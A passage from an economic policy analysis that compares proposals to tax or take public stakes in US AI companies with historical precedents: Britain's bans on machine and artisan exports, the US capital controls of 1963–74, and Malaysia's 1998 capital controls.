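| One-off charge on new foreign purchases | 12.0 | 48.0 |
| Extra 20-point tax on foreigners' dividends | 11.4 | 48.6 |
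| Half of all shares go to a public fund | 6.0 | 54.0 |

The dividend tax raises so little because it reaches only the $3bn that foreigners receive in cash. The public fund raises far more, but it still leaves foreigners half of what they had, and it cuts American private shareholders' portion from $48bn to $24bn.

Sanders would let foreigners own AI shares, which China's limits on investment in its AI firms can prevent, but his bill would send the cash payments only to people in America. On the Senate floor, he justified the tax by arguing that AI rests on the knowledge of humanity, so "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity".

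The payout rule could also let profits flow abroad again. Fast-growing companies rarely pay large dividends, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to pay out 5% of its value every year. Unless the law restricted who could buy them, some buyers would be foreign.

Critics have focused on incentives. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that the tax would reach well beyond the leading firms. Analysts interviewed by The Center Square expected companies to move abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved offshore but kept its American management or most of its shareholders, but it would not cover a new company that started abroad. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government could hardly regulate these companies, buy from them and prosecute them impartially as their largest shareholder, as Leddy reports in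 *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders had no official cosponsors when he released the bill's text, and Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law in a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

President Trump has floated a looser version of the same idea. On 5 June 2026 he told reporters that he wanted to make the public partners in the AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that Trump's administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but that there was no legal mechanism for giving Americans equity in the AI labs. Trump had ordered work on a sovereign wealth fund in February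 2025, but DeHaven noted that no fund existed and that an executive order could not create one. The cabinet had not agreed on a design. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign fund, while Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a federal savings scheme for American children.

In July Trump promised that AI companies would make "a contribution to the people of our country" but declined to say what form it would take (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public 'contribution' from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). The form would determine who pays. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes one version in which OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund and Anthropic would stay out. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged company, every existing owner's stake would shrink by a twentieth. SoftBank's would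 fall from 13% to 12.35%, a loss of about $5.5bn at the June valuation.

By late November, the nearest thing to a contribution that had emerged was a gift from a founder. Bessent said on 20 November that one of Anthropic's founders would soon make a large donation to Trump Accounts, EconoTimes reported, but he did not name the person or the sum. Only children with American Social Security numbers can have these accounts, so foreigners abroad would not benefit, but the gift would not reduce foreign shareholders' profits either.

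### What taxing foreign money costs

AI companies need a lot of capital. Anthropic expects to keep about $117bn from its November share sales, but according to Zinner it has committed to spending roughly $900bn over many years, nearly all of it on computing. Keeping out foreign investors would also be hard to reconcile with the administration's own projects. SoftBank and MGX were among the first backers of Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI launched at the White House in January 2025.

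Suppose a company needs $100bn for data centres and foreigners supply $20bn of it. All its investors want a 10% return. The government takes a fifth of what foreigners earn, so they need 12.5% before tax to end up with 10%. If the company cannot replace them, it has to offer 12.5% to everyone, because each share pays the same. Its yearly cost of capital rises from $10bn to $12.5bn. The government collects $0.5bn of the extra $2.5bn, and the other $2bn goes to American investors. The company no longer builds some data centres that would have earned 11%.

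This example is unfavourable to the tax, and the harm could be smaller for two reasons. If American savers would supply the missing $20bn for slightly more than 10%, the company's costs would hardly rise. Foreigners might also accept a lower return if they had nowhere else to invest in AI of the same quality. A government can then tax some of the companies' rent without driving investors away. The cost of taxing foreigners therefore depends on how far the country's AI companies are ahead of their rivals. It would rise if those rivals caught up, as Graylin and Rosenwasser believe they are doing.

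A government can take existing shares without deterring new investment only if nobody expects it to do so again. Sanders describes his tax as one-time, but each new company would owe it once its sales reached $200m. An investor who puts $100 into a start-up and wants $110 back would need the stake to be worth $220, because the government would take half. This would apply to American and foreign investors alike, giving both a reason to invest abroad.

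Other governments could also tax Americans in return. Americans held $15.2tn of foreign shares at the end of 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Preliminary Annual Report on U.S. Portfolio Holdings of Foreign Securities* (2026). These included $668bn in Taiwan, home of TSMC, and $598bn in the Netherlands, home of ASML. Not all of these shares are in chip companies, but they give Americans a share of the profits of the foreign firms that supply their AI industry.

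Barring foreigners from owning AI shares would also not stop their net claims on the United States from growing while it runs a current account deficit. They would buy something else instead, perhaps government bonds. Americans would then keep more of the profits if AI succeeded, but they would bear more of the losses if it disappointed and would still owe interest on the bonds. Brookings regards growing foreign debt as a more serious vulnerability than foreign shareholdings because shareholders absorb part of any fall in prices.

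## Britain's ban on exporting machines and skilled workers

Britain, the first country to industrialise, tried to keep its industrial know-how at home. In 1718 Parliament made it a crime to lure skilled workers abroad, and in 1774 it banned the export of tools for making cotton goods, just as new spinning machines were transforming the trade. It lifted the ban on recruiting workers in 1824 and the export ban in 1843.

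### The laws and their enforcement

French recruiting prompted much of the legislation. John Holker, a Catholic born near Manchester, spent several decades collecting British tools and samples for the French government and persuading experienced workmen to move to France. Parliament responded with a series of Acts, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, a history from a network of industrial heritage sites.

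The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, summarised the penalties in June 1817. Under the 1718 Act, anyone who enticed an artisan to leave the king's dominions faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. An Act of 1749 raised the penalty to £500 and a year in prison for each worker, and doubled both for a second offence. British diplomats could also order an artisan working abroad to come home. If he did not return within six months, he lost his property in Britain and his right to inherit any, and the law treated him as a foreigner.

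Another notice in The Gazette lists the penalties for exporting tools. Anyone who put wool or silk tools on a foreign-bound ship forfeited them and owed £200. A captain who knowingly took them aboard owed £100, and a customs officer who knowingly let them through owed £100 and lost his post. Half of each fine went to whoever brought the case. Between 1774 and 1786 Parliament extended these penalties to machines for the cotton, iron and steel industries, and to their parts, models and plans.

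In *Damming the Flood*, the historian David Jeremy (1977) traced the policy through the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the enforcement. He concluded that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. Emigrants could lie, for example. Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools, defended lying by telling the customs officers there that an oath belongs to the man who imposes it.

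In 1824 a House of Commons committee found that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to stop a determined artisan from leaving Britain, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Workers did not clearly understand the penalties, though the government was still publishing them in The Gazette in 1823. Many artisans who had gone abroad stayed there because they wrongly believed that the law would punish them for having left, so the ban also kept some skilled workers out of Britain.

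### How men and machines got out

*British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) reports that Samuel Slater decided to leave Derbyshire after he read in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a premium to a textile machine builder. Slater had trained in a cotton mill, and in 1790 he built water-powered spinning machines in Rhode Island, largely from memory. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, began building machines around 1800 for the wool mills of Verviers, in what is now Belgium. In 1817 his son John founded a works at Seraing that became one of Europe's largest engineering firms.

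Machines were much less useful without skilled workers. In 1783 a spinning mule, then one of the most advanced spinning machines, reached Philadelphia from England. Joseph Hague had built the city's first known spinning jenny, a simpler machine, but he could not assemble the mule.

In 1824 British experts disagreed before Parliament about what a foreigner needed to copy a machine. Henry Maudslay and other London engineers thought the French could work from encyclopaedia drawings. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk thought even models were not enough and the French would need a full-size machine. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, believed the French had obtained English machines but failed to get them working. Jeremy thinks that Maudslay, a pioneer of precision tools for cutting metal, probably overestimated foreigners who did not yet have such tools.

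Foreigners soon acquired the machines and skilled workers that Britain tried to keep at home. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's research, describes how know-how passed from individual artisans to small teams of specialists and then into machine tools. British policy was slow to adapt to these changes.

Smugglers also took out complete machines. An MP told the Commons in February 1841 that, by the machine makers' figures, smuggling added 10% to 25% to the price of small machines, 40% to 50% to that of bulky ones, and 25% on average to that of a whole cotton mill (Hansard, *Exportation of machinery*). One exporter boasted of shipping 500 blades for finishing woollen cloth as "chaff cutters". In an 1825 Commons debate, also in Hansard, an MP said that France charged a 35% duty on English machinery that Britain allowed out, but readily admitted a machine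 if the importer swore that it was smuggled.

These prices limit the share of smuggled machinery that customs officers can have seized. A smuggler who buys machinery for £100 and sells it for £125 breaks even if he loses one load in five, because the sale of four loads at £125 covers the purchase of five at £100. He also had to pay for shipping and bribes, so the true share was probably lower. The machine makers wanted the ban lifted, so they had a reason to make smuggling look easy. But even at a 75% premium, the highest figure in the debate, officers could have seized no more than about three loads in seven.

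### Exports by licence

Parliament let artisans leave from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting many machines. The Board of Trade could license exceptions, and had already been doing so. William Huskisson, the Board's president, admitted in 1825 that he had allowed the export of hydraulic presses and other machines, which was "perhaps not strictly legal".

Huskisson allowed the export of bulky machines that contained a lot of raw material, and restricted modern ones whose value lay in their design. James Emerson Tennent, the MP for Belfast, said in the 1841 debate that in practice officials allowed the export of any machine driven by a screw an inch and a half thick. The most ingenious machines could therefore be exported if they were heavy enough. Exporters could get licences for machines that prepared fibre for spinning, but not for those that spun it.

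Tools could be exported without a licence, and these included planing machines up to thirty feet long and lathes that finished iron beams in hours instead of weeks. Tennent complained that Britain was giving foreigners the tree while refusing them the fruit. One machine maker estimated that yearly tool exports were nearly enough to equip eight or ten of the country's largest machine works.

Recorded machinery exports rose from £60,028 in 1831 to £387,096 in 1840, and exports to Europe rose thirteenfold. These figures exclude smuggled machinery.

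### Why Parliament lifted the ban

Textile makers wanted to keep the best machines to themselves, while machine makers wanted to sell to anyone. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), the inventor Charles Babbage quoted a Commons committee's view that foreigners lacked the capital and enterprise to compete much with Britain's main manufacturers. Babbage thought the ban sacrificed the machine makers' interests.

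According to Hansard, petitioners from Nottingham warned in 1825 that if foreigners could buy the machines, manufacturers would have to follow them abroad. Others feared that foreign orders would raise the price of machinery at home, where mills were already waiting up to eighteen months for it. They also pointed to Scotland, which had bought its first cotton machines from Lancashire and soon learned to make its own. Huskisson favoured repeal but would not act while the manufacturers were so alarmed.

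In May 1826 Manchester machine makers petitioned Parliament about £20,000 of foreign orders that they could not fill. Foreign agents were recruiting workmen in the city and, according to the petition in Hansard, promised to stop if Britain allowed the machines to be exported. Inventors also complained that they could patent a machine in France, but if they could not export it, they had to open a factory there or sell the patent to a foreigner for a fraction of its worth.

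By 1841 the ban had fewer defenders. France, Belgium, Switzerland, Prussia and Russia had their own machine works. The Spectator reported in June that even witnesses who supported the ban admitted that machines got out of Britain easily. They said an effective law would have to cover all hardware, and even iron and steel. Many cotton manufacturers were also campaigning against the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, and did not want to demand free trade in food while opposing it in machines. Linen spinners had already offered to accept repeal of the machine ban if it would dissuade France from taxing their yarn.

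The 1841 committee recommended repeal, but the machine makers had to wait until 1843, when William Gladstone, then president of the Board of Trade, took a bill through the Commons. According to Hansard, Colonel Sibthorp opposed it as a step towards free trade, which he hated.

### Did the ban slow Britain's rivals?

Tennent thought the ban had spurred continental countries to build their own machines, but he also thought their willingness to pay large premiums for British ones showed how much they still needed them. A linen mill at Ghent had cost about £8 a spindle, when better machinery would have cost £4 10s to £5 in Belfast and less in England. Smuggling and inferior local machines explain part of that gap, but iron and coal were also more expensive on the Continent.

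Another MP's figures suggest that the extra cost was bearable. He supposed that a mill with £60,000 of machinery might have wages and profits totalling about £60,000 a year. A 25% premium on the machinery would add £15,000, or £1,500 a year over ten years, ignoring interest. That is 2.5% of the mill's yearly wages and profits. A 75% premium would come to 7.5%. Continental mills also paid lower wages, which could have offset some of the premium.

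Economic historians also disagree. Réka Juhász, citing Saxonhouse and Wright, raises the possibility that the ban held back the French cotton industry. Pseudoerasmus (2016) doubts this in a blog post, *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, because the ban was probably porous and New England's mills were arguably ahead of Lancashire's. But one of the two innovations the post cites for New England, the fully automatic loom, arrived decades after the ban was repealed, which weakens that example.

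Juhász's own results also count against the ban having had a large effect. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* compares regions of the French Empire during the Napoleonic Wars of 1803 to 1815, when fighting and blockade shielded some regions from British trade more than others. The better-protected regions expanded mechanised spinning more. French spinners could get machines when they had a market for their yarn, even though Britain's ban was in full force. Competition from cheap British yarn seems to have held them back more than any shortage of technology.

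That was possible partly because early spinning machines were simple. During the First World War, Chinese cotton mills could not get British machines, which were by then far more complex, and the industry expanded little until the war ended, even though it faced less foreign competition. The 1774 ban probably made rivals' mills more expensive and worse for a time, and reduced Britain's machine sales. It's hard to find a country that failed to industrialise because of the ban.

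### Machines, yarn and AI models

AI engineers can take their know-how with them as easily as Slater did. The United States could hardly confiscate the property of an engineer who took a job abroad, and most of its leading AI researchers trained in other countries, so many of them have somewhere else to go.

In a country that leads in AI today, AI companies and chipmakers would lobby against export restrictions, as Britain's machine makers did. Banks or drug firms that wanted the best AI for themselves would be in the position of the textile mills, which held off repeal for almost twenty years after Huskisson first favoured it. Modern AI companies are much larger than a Manchester machine works, and their lobbying would probably be harder to resist.

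The ban's gap for tools also has a close parallel in AI. A model that writes software and helps with research can help a customer build a rival model, much as an exported lathe helped a Prussian workshop build looms.

However, a spinning machine had to be in the customer's mill to be useful, whereas an AI company can keep its model on servers at home and sell only the answers. This is closer to exporting yarn, which Britain allowed freely throughout the ban. The company can cut off a customer at once, without officials having to search ships. Foreigners may still learn from the answers, as Davidson points out, and smugglers can move AI chips much as they moved machinery.

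Stealing an AI model would do more damage than smuggling out a machine. Smugglers had to carry each machine across the border and charged for every one, whereas a model's trained parameters are a file that anyone who has it can copy for almost nothing. The thief would also have less need for a skilled emigrant like Samuel Slater, because engineers in many countries already know how to run such models, though they would need enough computing hardware.

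## American controls on money going abroad, 1963 to 1974

From July 1963 to January 1974, the United States, the leading economy after the Second World War, tried to keep some of its money at home, as Britain had done with its best machines. This is probably the nearest precedent for a dominant economy restricting the outflow of its own capital, although the government wanted to protect its gold reserves rather than keep the gains from a boom.

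### Why a rich country was losing gold

The United States had promised to exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, but Americans were sending more dollars abroad than foreigners sent back. Kennedy (1963), in *Special Message to the Congress on Balance of Payments*, put this deficit at $3.9bn in 1960 and $2.2bn in 1962. Foreign governments exchanged some of the surplus dollars for gold.

The deficit came from heavy private lending and investment abroad and from government spending on troops and aid, not from trade. Commercial exports exceeded imports by $4.3bn in 1962. Americans and their government owned $27bn more abroad than they owed to foreigners, but the country was like a bank whose loans are sound but slow to come due, while its depositors can ask for gold at any time. Controls could only change the mix of assets the country held, so that Americans bought fewer foreign bonds and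 the Treasury kept more gold.

American purchases of foreign bonds and shares were the fastest-growing flow of money abroad. They rose from $850m in 1960 to a yearly rate of over $1.5bn in early 1963, largely because foreigners could borrow more cheaply in New York than at home. Kennedy saw three ways to slow them. Higher long-term interest rates would have increased unemployment, and he rejected direct controls as "contrary to our basic precept of free markets". He chose the Interest Equalization Tax, which would add about one percentage point to foreigners' borrowing costs, and expected to drop it after 1965.

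### How the tax removed the gain

An American who bought a foreign bond or share from a foreigner paid the interest equalization tax once, on top of the price. The Senate Finance Committee's *Interest Equalization Tax Act* (1964) lists rates from 2.75% for bonds with three years left to run to 15% for the longest bonds and all shares.

Suppose American bonds yield 4.5% and equally safe foreign bonds yield 5.5%. An investor who buys a ten-year foreign bond for $1,000 also pays $77 in tax. The bond pays $55 a year and returns the $1,000 at the end, but not the $77. The yield on the $1,077 spent is therefore only 4.53%, so the tax removes almost all of the extra percentage point. The tax is higher on longer bonds because the investor collects the extra interest for more years.

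| Years to maturity | Tax | Yield before tax | Yield after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.75% | 5.5% | 4.50% |
| 10 | 7.70% | 5.5% | 4.53% |
| 20 | 12.25% | 5.5% | 4.55% |
| 30 | 15.00% | 5.5% | 4.57% |

The tax on foreign shares, like the proposed Market Access Charge, mattered less the longer an investor held them. Someone who expected 8% a year from foreign shares and 7% from American ones would have had to hold the foreign shares for 15 years to make up for the tax.

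Congress passed the tax in September 1964 but backdated it to 19 July 1963, the day after Kennedy's message. Investors had acted as if it were already in force. Klopstock, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wrote in *Impact of Euro-Markets on the United States Balance of Payments* that the tax virtually closed the New York market to bonds from almost all industrial countries.

### Two more programmes to close the gaps

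The tax did not at first cover bank loans, so foreign borrowers went to American banks. According to Johnson's (1965) *Special Message to the Congress on International Balance of Payments*, the banks increased their long-term foreign loans by almost $1bn, or more than a third, in 1964. Most of the money went to other industrial countries, and only 15% of the money lent to them paid for American exports. Johnson concluded that the loans were replacing bond issues, and in February 1965 he extended the tax to bank loans of a year or more.

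He also asked banks to limit their foreign lending voluntarily. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, set a ceiling for each bank. The ceilings did not cover loans that a bank's foreign branches made with money raised abroad, an exemption that later proved important. *The Euro-Currency Markets and the International Activities of Canadian Banks* (Clendenning, 1976), a study for the Economic Council of Canada, describes the limits as mandatory from 1968, when the Federal Reserve gained powers to enforce them. The Federal Reserve's own staff still called them voluntary in 1971.

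The third programme covered companies that built or bought businesses abroad. Johnson had also asked them for restraint in 1965, and from 1 January 1968 the Commerce Department enforced limits that varied by destination. In developing countries, a company's new investment could reach 110% of its 1965–66 average. In a middle group that included Britain and Japan, the limit was 65%. In most of continental Western Europe, companies could send no new money from the United States and could reinvest only part of their local profits.

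Companies also had to bring home at least as much profit as they had brought home on average between 1964 and 1966. This is the most relevant rule of the three programmes for AI, because it applied to money that had never entered the United States. An AI company could leave its foreign profits in an Irish subsidiary, and a tax on Americans who buy foreign bonds would not apply to them.

### What the Federal Reserve's staff found

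In the Federal Reserve Board's *Do the Restraints on U.S. Capital Outflows Improve the Balance of Payments?* (1971), four economists first estimated the gross savings, meaning the money that would have left by the controlled routes without the programmes. They then looked for leakage, which included American money leaving by other routes, foreign money that stayed out of the United States, and exports that American firms lost.

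| Programme | Basis of the estimate | Gross saving |
|---|---|---|
| Tax: newly issued securities | Purchases before and after the tax | Well under $200m a year |
| Tax: existing foreign shares | Americans keep a constant part of their share portfolios abroad | At most $3bn–$4bn in all, 1963–70 |
| Bank limits | Foreign loans keep their 1962 share of banks' portfolios | $2.8bn fewer loans at the end of 1970 |
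| Company controls | Parent companies' long-term borrowing abroad | Over $2bn a year, 1968–70 |
| Company controls | Foreign subsidiaries' greater use of local loans | About $1.75bn a year, 1968–70 |

The staff offered these figures with "genuine hesitation". The first figure comes from the March draft. The staff dropped it from the April version and suggested that the tax had held back much more in 1970, when American interest rates had fallen. The last figure is doubtful because subsidiaries in Canada, which had been exempt since March 1968, were also borrowing more locally. Credit was also tight in the United States in 1968 and 1969, and some companies would have borrowed abroad anyway.

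The staff could roughly estimate only two leaks. Foreigners who bought bonds that American companies issued in Europe might otherwise have bought securities in New York, and the staff doubted that this cost more than a few hundred million dollars a year. Foreigners also moved deposits from New York to banks in Europe that paid higher interest. The staff thought this might cost a similar amount. They saw little direct harm to exports. Unrecorded flows, where secret transfers would show up, had run at about $1bn a year before the controls and did not clearly grow because of them.

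The staff did not total the figures. Excluding the subsidiaries' local loans, the gross savings come to about $3bn a year, and two leaks of $300m each would have cancelled about a fifth of that.

That sum omits the leak the staff found hardest to measure. When Americans lend less abroad, credit in other countries becomes scarcer and interest rates there rise. Foreigners then keep more of their own money at home and buy fewer American goods. Foreign central banks can prevent this by creating enough credit to make up the difference, but if they do not, most of the savings may disappear. The staff had no evidence on how far the central banks had done this, and they expected all leaks to grow as people learned to get around the rules.

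They concluded that the programmes worked because they reinforced one another. Leakage under the tax alone had, by general agreement, been "extremely large". The March draft described the offsets with all three programmes in place as significant but incomplete, and the April version described the net gain as significant.

The controls did little to keep factories at home. American companies' spending on plant and equipment abroad rose from $9.3bn in 1967 to an estimated $13.2bn in 1970, and one economist cited by the staff found that the controls had virtually no effect on manufacturing investment. Companies paid for their foreign investment with foreign loans. The government could count this as success because it had wanted only the financing to change. The same result would be a failure for a government that wanted its AI companies to build their data centres at home.

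### The budget office's dissent

The staff were partly answering "Capital Controls: Questionable Results and Undoubted Costs", a paper that the White House's Office of Management and Budget had circulated on 2 March 1971. The paper concluded that detailed studies had found "absolutely no evidence of any effect on the balance of payments". The budget office relied on three studies, and the staff disputed its use of each.

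The first study, by the economist Richard Cooper, found that other flows had cancelled the effect of the tax. But it covered the period before the other programmes began, and by 1969 Cooper had concluded that the combined programmes had a significant net effect.

The second, by the Center for Political Research, quoted New York bankers who said the company controls had seriously affected only about half a dozen firms. The staff replied that the bankers must have meant effects on the firms' building plans, not on how the firms paid for them.

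The third and most ambitious study, by Arthur Laffer, used monthly data from 1959 to 1964 to predict how much American banks would lend abroad and how much foreigners would deposit with them. Laffer treated any difference between the actual and predicted amounts after January 1965 as the effect of the bank limits. Over eighteen months, the limits seemed to have reduced American lending and foreign deposits by about the same amount, leaving no gain. When the Federal Reserve Board staff continued his calculation to September 1970, it implied instead that the limits had led foreigners to put far more money into American banks, which the staff called nonsense. Most of that money had come from American banks borrowing from their own foreign branches. Even before the limits began, Laffer's equations had explained less than half of the variation in either flow.

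The Federal Reserve staff showed that the budget office had claimed too much, but their own case rested on judgement, and they called all such estimates "informed guesses". The Federal Reserve ran the limits on banks, so it was partly assessing its own work. The staff deliberately did not consider whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

Kwack (1974), in *A Note on the Balance of Payments Effects of the U.S. Capital Controls*, simulated the three programmes' effects from 1965 to 1970 to see how long any gain to the balance of payments would last. Kwack reasoned that Americans who invest less abroad today earn less from abroad later. In the model, investors aim to hold a certain fraction of their wealth in foreign assets, and controls lower that fraction. The gain is large while investors adjust, and then shrinks.

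Suppose controls eventually leave Americans with $10bn less in foreign assets than they would otherwise have. If those assets would have grown by 5% a year and earned 8% a year, Americans send $0.5bn less abroad each year but receive $0.8bn less in income. The balance of payments is then $0.3bn a year worse than without controls.

The Federal Reserve staff had a partial answer to this argument. If Americans had sent the money abroad, foreigners would have held more dollars and earned interest on them, so the loss is only the difference between that interest and what Americans would have earned abroad. The difference might be small for a company that borrowed in Frankfurt instead of Chicago, but it could be large for a saver who missed years of growth in foreign shares. Investors in a country that leads in AI would face the same loss if their government kept them out of foreign markets.

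### The dollar market in London

The most lasting leak was the growth of a market in Eurodollars, which are dollar deposits at banks outside the United States. The market was centred on London.

Suppose a French exporter has $1m in a New York bank and moves it to a bank in London that pays more interest. The London bank then owns the deposit in New York and owes the exporter $1m. When the London bank lends the $1m to an Italian manufacturer, the New York deposit passes to the manufacturer. The $1m never leaves the American banking system, but the interest and fees from lending it go to London. The American controls applied to American lenders and investors, so they could not stop a French exporter, a London bank and an Italian manufacturer from dealing with one another in dollars.

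The Eurodollar market grew from $9bn in 1964 to $46bn in 1970 and $97bn in 1973, according to Bank for International Settlements figures reported by Clendenning. A market in long-term bonds, called Eurobonds, grew alongside it. At the end of 1968 about $9bn of Eurobonds were outstanding, of which American companies had issued some $3.5bn, according to Klopstock. These companies usually set up a finance company in Delaware that earned less than a fifth of its income in the United States, so that foreign bondholders did not owe a 30% American tax on their interest. The finance company sold dollar bonds to Europeans, kept the money in Eurodollar deposits until a foreign subsidiary needed it, and then invested it in that subsidiary. No money left the United States, so the scheme complied with the controls.

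The controls did more to expand the Eurobond market than the Eurodollar market. New Eurobond issues nearly doubled in 1964, after the tax began, and again in 1968, when the company limits became compulsory. But the Eurodollar market began in the mid-1950s, before any of the three programmes. One cause was an American banking rule, Regulation Q, which capped the interest that banks in the United States could pay on deposits and banned interest on deposits of less than thirty days. European banks paid depositors more and accepted thinner margins on loans. In 1957 a run on the pound led Britain to restrict the use of sterling in trade finance, and British banks turned to dollars. From 1958 most of Western Europe let foreigners convert its currencies freely, which widened the market further.

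Regulation Q also made the United States a large borrower of Eurodollars. When American interest rates rose above the regulation's cap on deposit rates in 1969, banks lost deposits at home and borrowed the money back through their London branches. Borrowers in the United States and Canada increased their use of Eurodollars by $7.6bn that year, nearly two-thirds of the Eurodollar market's growth. The controls on money going abroad had little to do with this borrowing, and American banks would probably have opened many of their foreign branches without them.

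The controls also held back less American money than the size of the market might suggest. In March 1968 the United States exempted deposits in Canadian banks, which gave Americans a legal way to hold dollars abroad. Klopstock found that these deposits did not increase, and concluded that high American interest rates were also keeping money at home.

Still, because of the controls, London gained business that New York had been winning. The SEC Historical Society's *The Imperial SEC?*, a history of American securities regulation, cites the view that the controls made London the centre of international finance again. In a May 1974 speech, A. A. Sommer, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, described an American market "with its huge resources frozen inside its borders".

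The Interest Equalization Tax acted much like an export control on the service of raising dollars for foreigners. Foreign borrowers found the same service elsewhere, and American banks and companies helped to provide it. AI firms could likewise serve foreign customers from abroad if their government restricted sales from home but not the work of their foreign subsidiaries. Moving would be harder for an AI firm than for a bank, because a London branch in 1968 needed little more than offices and staff, while an AI firm would need advanced chips and a copy of its model abroad.

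### Canada, Japan and Europe

Davenport (1963) wrote in *Mr. Kennedy's Gold Dollar*, a column in The Spectator, that stock markets hardly felt the shock of the tax "except in vulnerable Canada". Canada had long relied on New York for capital. Three days after Kennedy's message, it won an exemption for new Canadian bonds and shares in return for promising not to build up its reserves by borrowing in the United States. In effect, this capped the reserves at about $2.7bn.

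Canada struck a new bargain with the United States after each later programme. In December 1965 it kept its access to American insurers and other long-term lenders by lowering the cap on its foreign exchange reserves to $2.6bn. In January 1968 the United States limited what its companies could invest abroad. The limits threatened to cut American investment in Canada by a third and set off a run on the Canadian dollar, and Canada had to borrow from the IMF and foreign central banks. In March the United States exempted Canada from the programmes almost entirely.

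This time Canada had to give more in return. It had to place part of its reserves in American securities that it could not resell, and to keep American money from passing through it to other countries. Its government asked Canadian banks not to increase their foreign-currency lending to third countries unless they raised the money in those countries. Clendenning likens the result to a monetary union of the two countries with a common policy towards outsiders. The arrangement also tied Canada's interest rates to American ones, since higher rates would have drawn in dollars and pushed its reserves over the cap. By 1972 Canada was trying to keep foreign money out and would gladly have given up the exemption to end its own restrictions.

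Japan got a smaller exemption. Its ambassador discussed the tax with George Ball, the under secretary of state, eleven days after Kennedy's message, State Department records show. American officials had to deal with Japan's "vigorous protests", according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, Vol. IX, 1961-63, Foreign Economic Policy*. In February 1965, when Johnson extended the tax to bank loans, he also exempted up to $100m a year of securities that the Japanese government issued or guaranteed. Japan never used the full amount, because rising American interest rates made borrowing in New York unattractive. Developing countries had been exempt from the start.

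European countries mostly found a substitute for American capital. Several restricted foreign borrowing in their own markets in 1963 and 1964, which pushed more borrowers into Eurobonds. Britain encouraged its banks to deal in dollars with foreigners while it kept controls on its own residents. By 1970, European governments had little reason to retaliate. Their economies were overheating, and Federal Reserve staff thought more American money would only have added to inflation. European governments had been less happy in 1969, when American banks borrowed so many Eurodollars that interest rates rose across Europe.

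### Removal

The controls did not keep the dollar linked to gold. When American interest rates fell in 1970, banks repaid their Eurodollar loans, and the dollars piled up in foreign central banks. In August 1971, four months after the staff reported a significant gain, President Nixon stopped selling gold to foreign governments. The controls may have delayed that decision, but they could not prevent it because they limited only some of the ways dollars left the country.

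The programmes continued for more than two years after their original purpose had gone. The government cut the tax to a quarter of a percentage point a year on 1 January 1974, and on 29 January it ended all three programmes. Oil prices had just risen sharply, and oil-importing countries needed to borrow heavily to pay their bills. Canada dropped its matching restrictions at once.

Foreigners could borrow freely in New York again, but the Eurodollar market still grew by more than a third in 1974, to $133bn. Clendenning expected American banks to keep many of their foreign branches, partly because the banks feared the controls might return.

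## Malaysia, Iceland and the studies of capital controls

Money escaped the American programmes mainly through a dollar market in London that Washington could not regulate. Malaysia had a smaller version of this problem in 1998, when traders in Singapore borrowed its currency, the ringgit, to bet against it. Malaysia managed to close that market. Ten years later Iceland stopped foreign investors from taking their money out, and let most of them withdraw it only after giving up part of it.

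### How Malaysia closed the offshore ringgit market

In 1997 investors pulled their money out of several fast-growing East Asian economies. Thailand, South Korea and Indonesia borrowed from the IMF, which lends to countries short of foreign currency, and agreed in return to let their currencies float, raise interest rates and cut spending. Malaysia did not borrow from the IMF. *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?* (Kaplan and Rodrik, 2002) puts its short-term foreign debt in 1996 at 42% of its currency reserves, against 284% in South Korea. But Malaysians owed a great deal to one another, and the stock market was worth 310% of GDP, so a panic at home could still drain the reserves.

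The government first raised interest rates and cut spending, much as its neighbours had. The economy kept shrinking, and by mid-1998 the prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, wanted cheaper credit. But offshore ringgit deposits in Singapore paid 20% to 40% a year, far more than deposits in Malaysia, so money left the country and Malaysian firms struggled to borrow.

Suppose a trader in Singapore borrows 4.2m ringgit for three months at 30% a year and sells them for $1m. If the ringgit then falls to five to the dollar, the trader can repay the loan and interest, 4.515m ringgit, for $903,000 and keep $97,000. The trade works only if the ringgit falls and somebody outside Malaysia has ringgit to lend.

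On 1 September 1998 the government ordered holders to bring ringgit assets back from abroad and required all sales of them to go through authorised firms in Malaysia, which made offshore trading illegal. It also fixed the exchange rate at 3.80 to the dollar, about 10% above the market rate. At that rate the trader in the example needs $1.19m to repay the loan and loses $188,000. With the speculators gone, the central bank could cut its main interest rate from 9.5% to 8%.

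The government feared that foreigners would respond by selling their investments and leaving, so it barred them from taking the money out of the country for a year. It exempted trade payments and the profits of foreign-owned factories, because such direct investment had supplied 73% of Malaysia's net capital inflow in the early 1990s. Malaysia had kept relatively effective exchange controls for years, according to a summary of the measures by IIMA, a Japanese research institute, so officials were extending a system they already knew how to run.

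A ban with a fixed end date gives everyone a reason to leave on the same day. In February 1999 Malaysia's central bank replaced the ban with a levy on money taken out, with lower rates for money that had stayed longer. Money that arrived after that faced a levy only on its profits. Suppose a foreigner's 100 ringgit has grown to 110. A 10% levy on the 100 takes the whole gain, whereas a 10% levy on the profit takes one ringgit. The profits levy was closer to a ring-fence than the original ban was, because it let foreigners invest and took a share of what they earned. In September 1999 Malaysia lifted the restrictions on money already in the country.

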